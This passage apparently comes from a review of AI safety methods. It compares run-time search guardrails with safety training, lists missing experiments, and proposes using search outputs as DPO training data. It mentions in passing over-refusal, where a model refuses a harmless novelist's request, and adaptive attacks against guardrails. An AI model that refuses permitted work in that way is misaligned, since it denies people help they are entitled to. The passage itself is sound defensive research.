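Most of the run-time experiments already partly test combining run-time search with safety training. BarrierSteer and TSA both ran on models with some safety training, and both reduced the remaining harm, by their own measures. These tests show that a guardrail can reduce harm beyond what training does, but they can't show that training made the search easier because they don't include an otherwise identical model without the training.

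InferenceGuard comes closest to a full comparison. The share of responses within budget was 29% with neither safety training nor search, 76% with training alone, 91% with search alone and 100% with both, as scored by the same cost model that guided the search.

These comparisons omit two useful experiments. Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA and Safe RLHF separately, but didn't use LARA to choose among responses from the Safe RLHF model. Their reference model couldn't meet the strictest harm budget, and safety training might have made that possible. Tran and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers and BarrierSteer separately, so their results don't show whether a model with both would resist adaptive attacks better.

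A developer could also use the search to produce training data, by running it on a large collection of prompts before deployment and fine-tuning the model on the improved responses. For DPO, the original draft and its safer replacement would serve as the rejected and preferred responses. The developer would run each search once, and later users would get a safer first draft without waiting for a search. Neither Chittepu and colleagues nor Tran and colleagues use search results for training.

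Training on responses found by the search might reduce over-refusal, because the search can find a harmless version of the novelist's story, while ASGuard's training examples teach the model to refuse the request. But the model would also be trained to imitate any harmful response that the score wrongly accepts. That could make similar responses more likely for every user, instead of affecting one user as the same mistake does at run time, so the developer would need a second judge, and probably some human checks, before using the responses.
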